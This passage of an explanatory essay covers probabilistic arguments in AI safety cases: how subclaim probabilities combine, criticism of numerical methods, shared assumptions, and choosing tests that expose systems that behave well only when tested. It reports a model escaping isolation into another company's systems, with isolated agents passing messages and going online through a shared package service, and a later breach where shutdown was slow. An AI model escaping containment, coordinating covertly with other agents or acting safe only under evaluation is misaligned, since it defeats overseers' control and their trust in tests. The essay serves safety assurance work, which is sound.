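The middle figure is 0.95 to the fifth power, and the other two are the lowest and highest possible values. Each subclaim has a 0.05 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which it reaches only if no two can be false together. The top claim's probability is therefore at least 0.75. Barrett and colleagues write that independent doubts add up exactly, but independent failures sometimes coincide, which reduces the total to about 0.23. The top claim's probability is at most 0.95 because it cannot be more probable than any one of its subclaims.

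The lower bound is useful because it requires no assumption about how the subclaims are related. When the doubts are small, it is close to the product of the subclaims' probabilities, which assumes the subclaims are independent. When the doubts are larger, the two can differ a lot. Barrett and colleagues assigned probabilities to the seven components of their seven-day argument, including 0.6 for the claim about detecting attacks. The product was 0.2, while the lower bound was 0.

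To reach 95 per cent confidence in that part of the argument, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component by either method. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, especially for a component such as the claim that executives would shut down a profitable system. A complete safety case has many more components.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both produce very low figures for the top claim, whatever the argument looks like, because they treat every subclaim as one more thing that could go wrong, even though some subclaims provide further support for the same conclusion. Suppose testing would catch 90 per cent of the faults in a program, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, would independently catch 90 per cent. Only 1 per cent of faults would escape both, so the two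 subclaims together make the conclusion more secure than either would alone. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses different formulas depending on how the subclaims remove doubts about the claim above them.

This is an improvement, but it does not help with a bundle of separate safety traits. If one subclaim is that a system will not help with cyberattacks and another is that it will not deceive its users, the truth of one cannot make up for the failure of the other. The old arithmetic is right for such a bundle, and a low figure reflects the many ways the bundle could be false.

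### The case against numbers

Many safety engineers distrust these calculations. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn the varied evidence for a claim into a single number. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed such methods and found that their proponents usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical cases. Some of the methods gave implausible results.

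Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of problems with both verbal and numerical estimates of probability. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the words "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

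Barrett and colleagues tried to make the numbers less subjective by asking 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play different experts and estimate the probability of eight defeaters. The copies rated seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent likely, including that developers have an incentive not to shut systems down. They rated the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, 19 per cent likely. The answers varied little over ten runs, which shows only that the procedure is repeatable. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

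One alternative to using probabilities is to count defeaters, so that "6|8" means the developer has resolved six of eight. This better reflects how little anyone knows, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. Probabilities seem most useful for comparing arguments and finding weak parts, which is mainly how Bloomfield and Rushby have recommended using them. A figure of 0.77 for a top claim can warn readers that being fairly confident in each of five subclaims does not justify confidence in the conclusion, but it should not persuade anyone that the system is 77 per cent likely to be safe.

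### Missing subclaims and shared assumptions

Even well-supported subclaims may not establish the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give Holloway's example of a father who wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. All four claims could be true even if Tim had driven only twice, so the argument also needs a claim about his experience. More evidence for the other four would not reveal that this claim is missing.

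Assurance 2.0 deals with this by requiring separate support for the claim that the subclaims are sufficient. In the seven-day argument, the three time limits guarantee the total only if there is no delay between the steps, so Barrett and colleagues state that as a side-claim. Reviewers can then challenge it, but someone still has to think of the delay first. Developers who want their own system to pass are badly placed to do this, and Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws in the argument. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an arrangement of this kind, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring.

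A second difficulty arises when several subclaims depend on the same assumption. Suppose the five subclaims come from five evaluations, and each is 95 per cent probable if the system behaves outside tests as it does in them. That assumption is the original X, and all five subclaims still depend on it after "safe" has been divided into five traits. If its probability is 0.9, the argument supports the top claim only to about 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.70. Further tests that rely on the same assumption could raise the 0.77 towards 1, but they could not raise the argument's support for the top claim above 0.9. (The top claim might be true even if the assumption is false, but the tests would not have shown it.)

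If the probability of 0.95 for each subclaim already allows for the chance that a shared assumption is false, then sharing the assumption makes the subclaims more likely to be true together, and the top claim is more probable than it would be if they were independent. The top claim's probability is overstated when the figures leave out the chance that the assumption is false.

A weakness shared by backup safeguards is harmful even when the figures include it. If four safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. If they all fail for the same reason, they fail together once in ten cases. OpenAI had a problem of this kind in July 2026, when a model broke out of its isolation and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that were supposed to be separate left messages on an internal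 service for managing software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service. The subclaims "the agents cannot communicate" and "the agents cannot get online" both depended on that service, even though they look separate.

In September, a research model got limited internet access through a different flaw. This time the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Anyone who treated "monitoring and response" as one claim could have counted this as a success. Assessing the two separately shows that detection worked but the shutdown was slow. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and added blocks in two independent layers.

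### Choosing the next test

When a top claim needs every subclaim to be true and the subclaims are independent, a developer with limited time usually gains the most by improving the weakest one. Raising a subclaim's probability from 0.80 to 0.90 multiplies the probability of the top claim by 1.125, while raising one from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by only 1.04. Barrett and colleagues suggest also considering how likely each doubt is to be correct, whether it would undermine the logic of the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve.

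The same reasoning applies to choosing between tests. Suppose that, in the illustration with three kinds of system, the system has passed one conventional evaluation. The developer can repeat that evaluation, which the three kinds pass with probabilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2, or use a test that is harder to recognise, which they pass with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Kind of system | After the first pass | After passing the same test again | After passing the new test instead |
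|---|---|---|---|
| Safe everywhere | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Well-behaved only in tests | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Openly unsafe | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both tests are equally good at exposing an openly unsafe system, but the new one is better because it also distinguishes X from not-X. Passing it triples the odds of "safe everywhere" against "well-behaved only in tests", from 6:1 to 18:1, whereas passing the old test leaves them unchanged. If the developer had started with the new test, a single pass would have raised the probability of "safe everywhere" from 0.6 to 6/7, the limit that the old test could approach but never reach.

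Barrett and colleagues give a formula from Assurance 2.0 that explains the difference. A second piece of evidence, E₂, multiplies the probability of a claim C by

P(E₂|C∧E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

where E₁ is the first piece. So E₂ helps most when it is likely if the claim is true but would otherwise be surprising, given what we already know. After one pass, the developer should expect the system to pass the old test again with a probability of 0.89, so another pass multiplies the probability of "safe everywhere" by 0.95 / 0.89, or about 1.07. The probability of passing the new test is only 0.76, so the factor is 0.90 / 0.76, or about 1.18. A test on a new subject brings no such benefit if the system recognises it as easily as the old one.

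The developer has to choose a test before knowing the result, and the new test is more likely to produce a failure (24 per cent against 11). A failure on either test would lower the probability of "safe everywhere" to about a third. Averaged over passing and failing, the probability stays at 0.79 with either test, as it must with any test. But the tests differ in whether their results can change a decision. If the company will release the system only when the probability of "safe everywhere" reaches 0.9, no number of passes on the old test can justify a release, while the new test has a 76 per cent chance of justifying one.

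All of this depends on the assumed 0.3 chance that a system that behaves well only in tests would pass the new test. If the true chance is 0.6, a pass raises the probability of "safe everywhere" to 0.88. If it is 0.9, the result is 0.84, no better than repeating the old test. Researchers could estimate this chance by running the new test on models deliberately trained to misbehave only in certain contexts. The safety case should include that estimate as a subclaim with its own evidence, because without it the developer cannot show that the new test is better than the old one.
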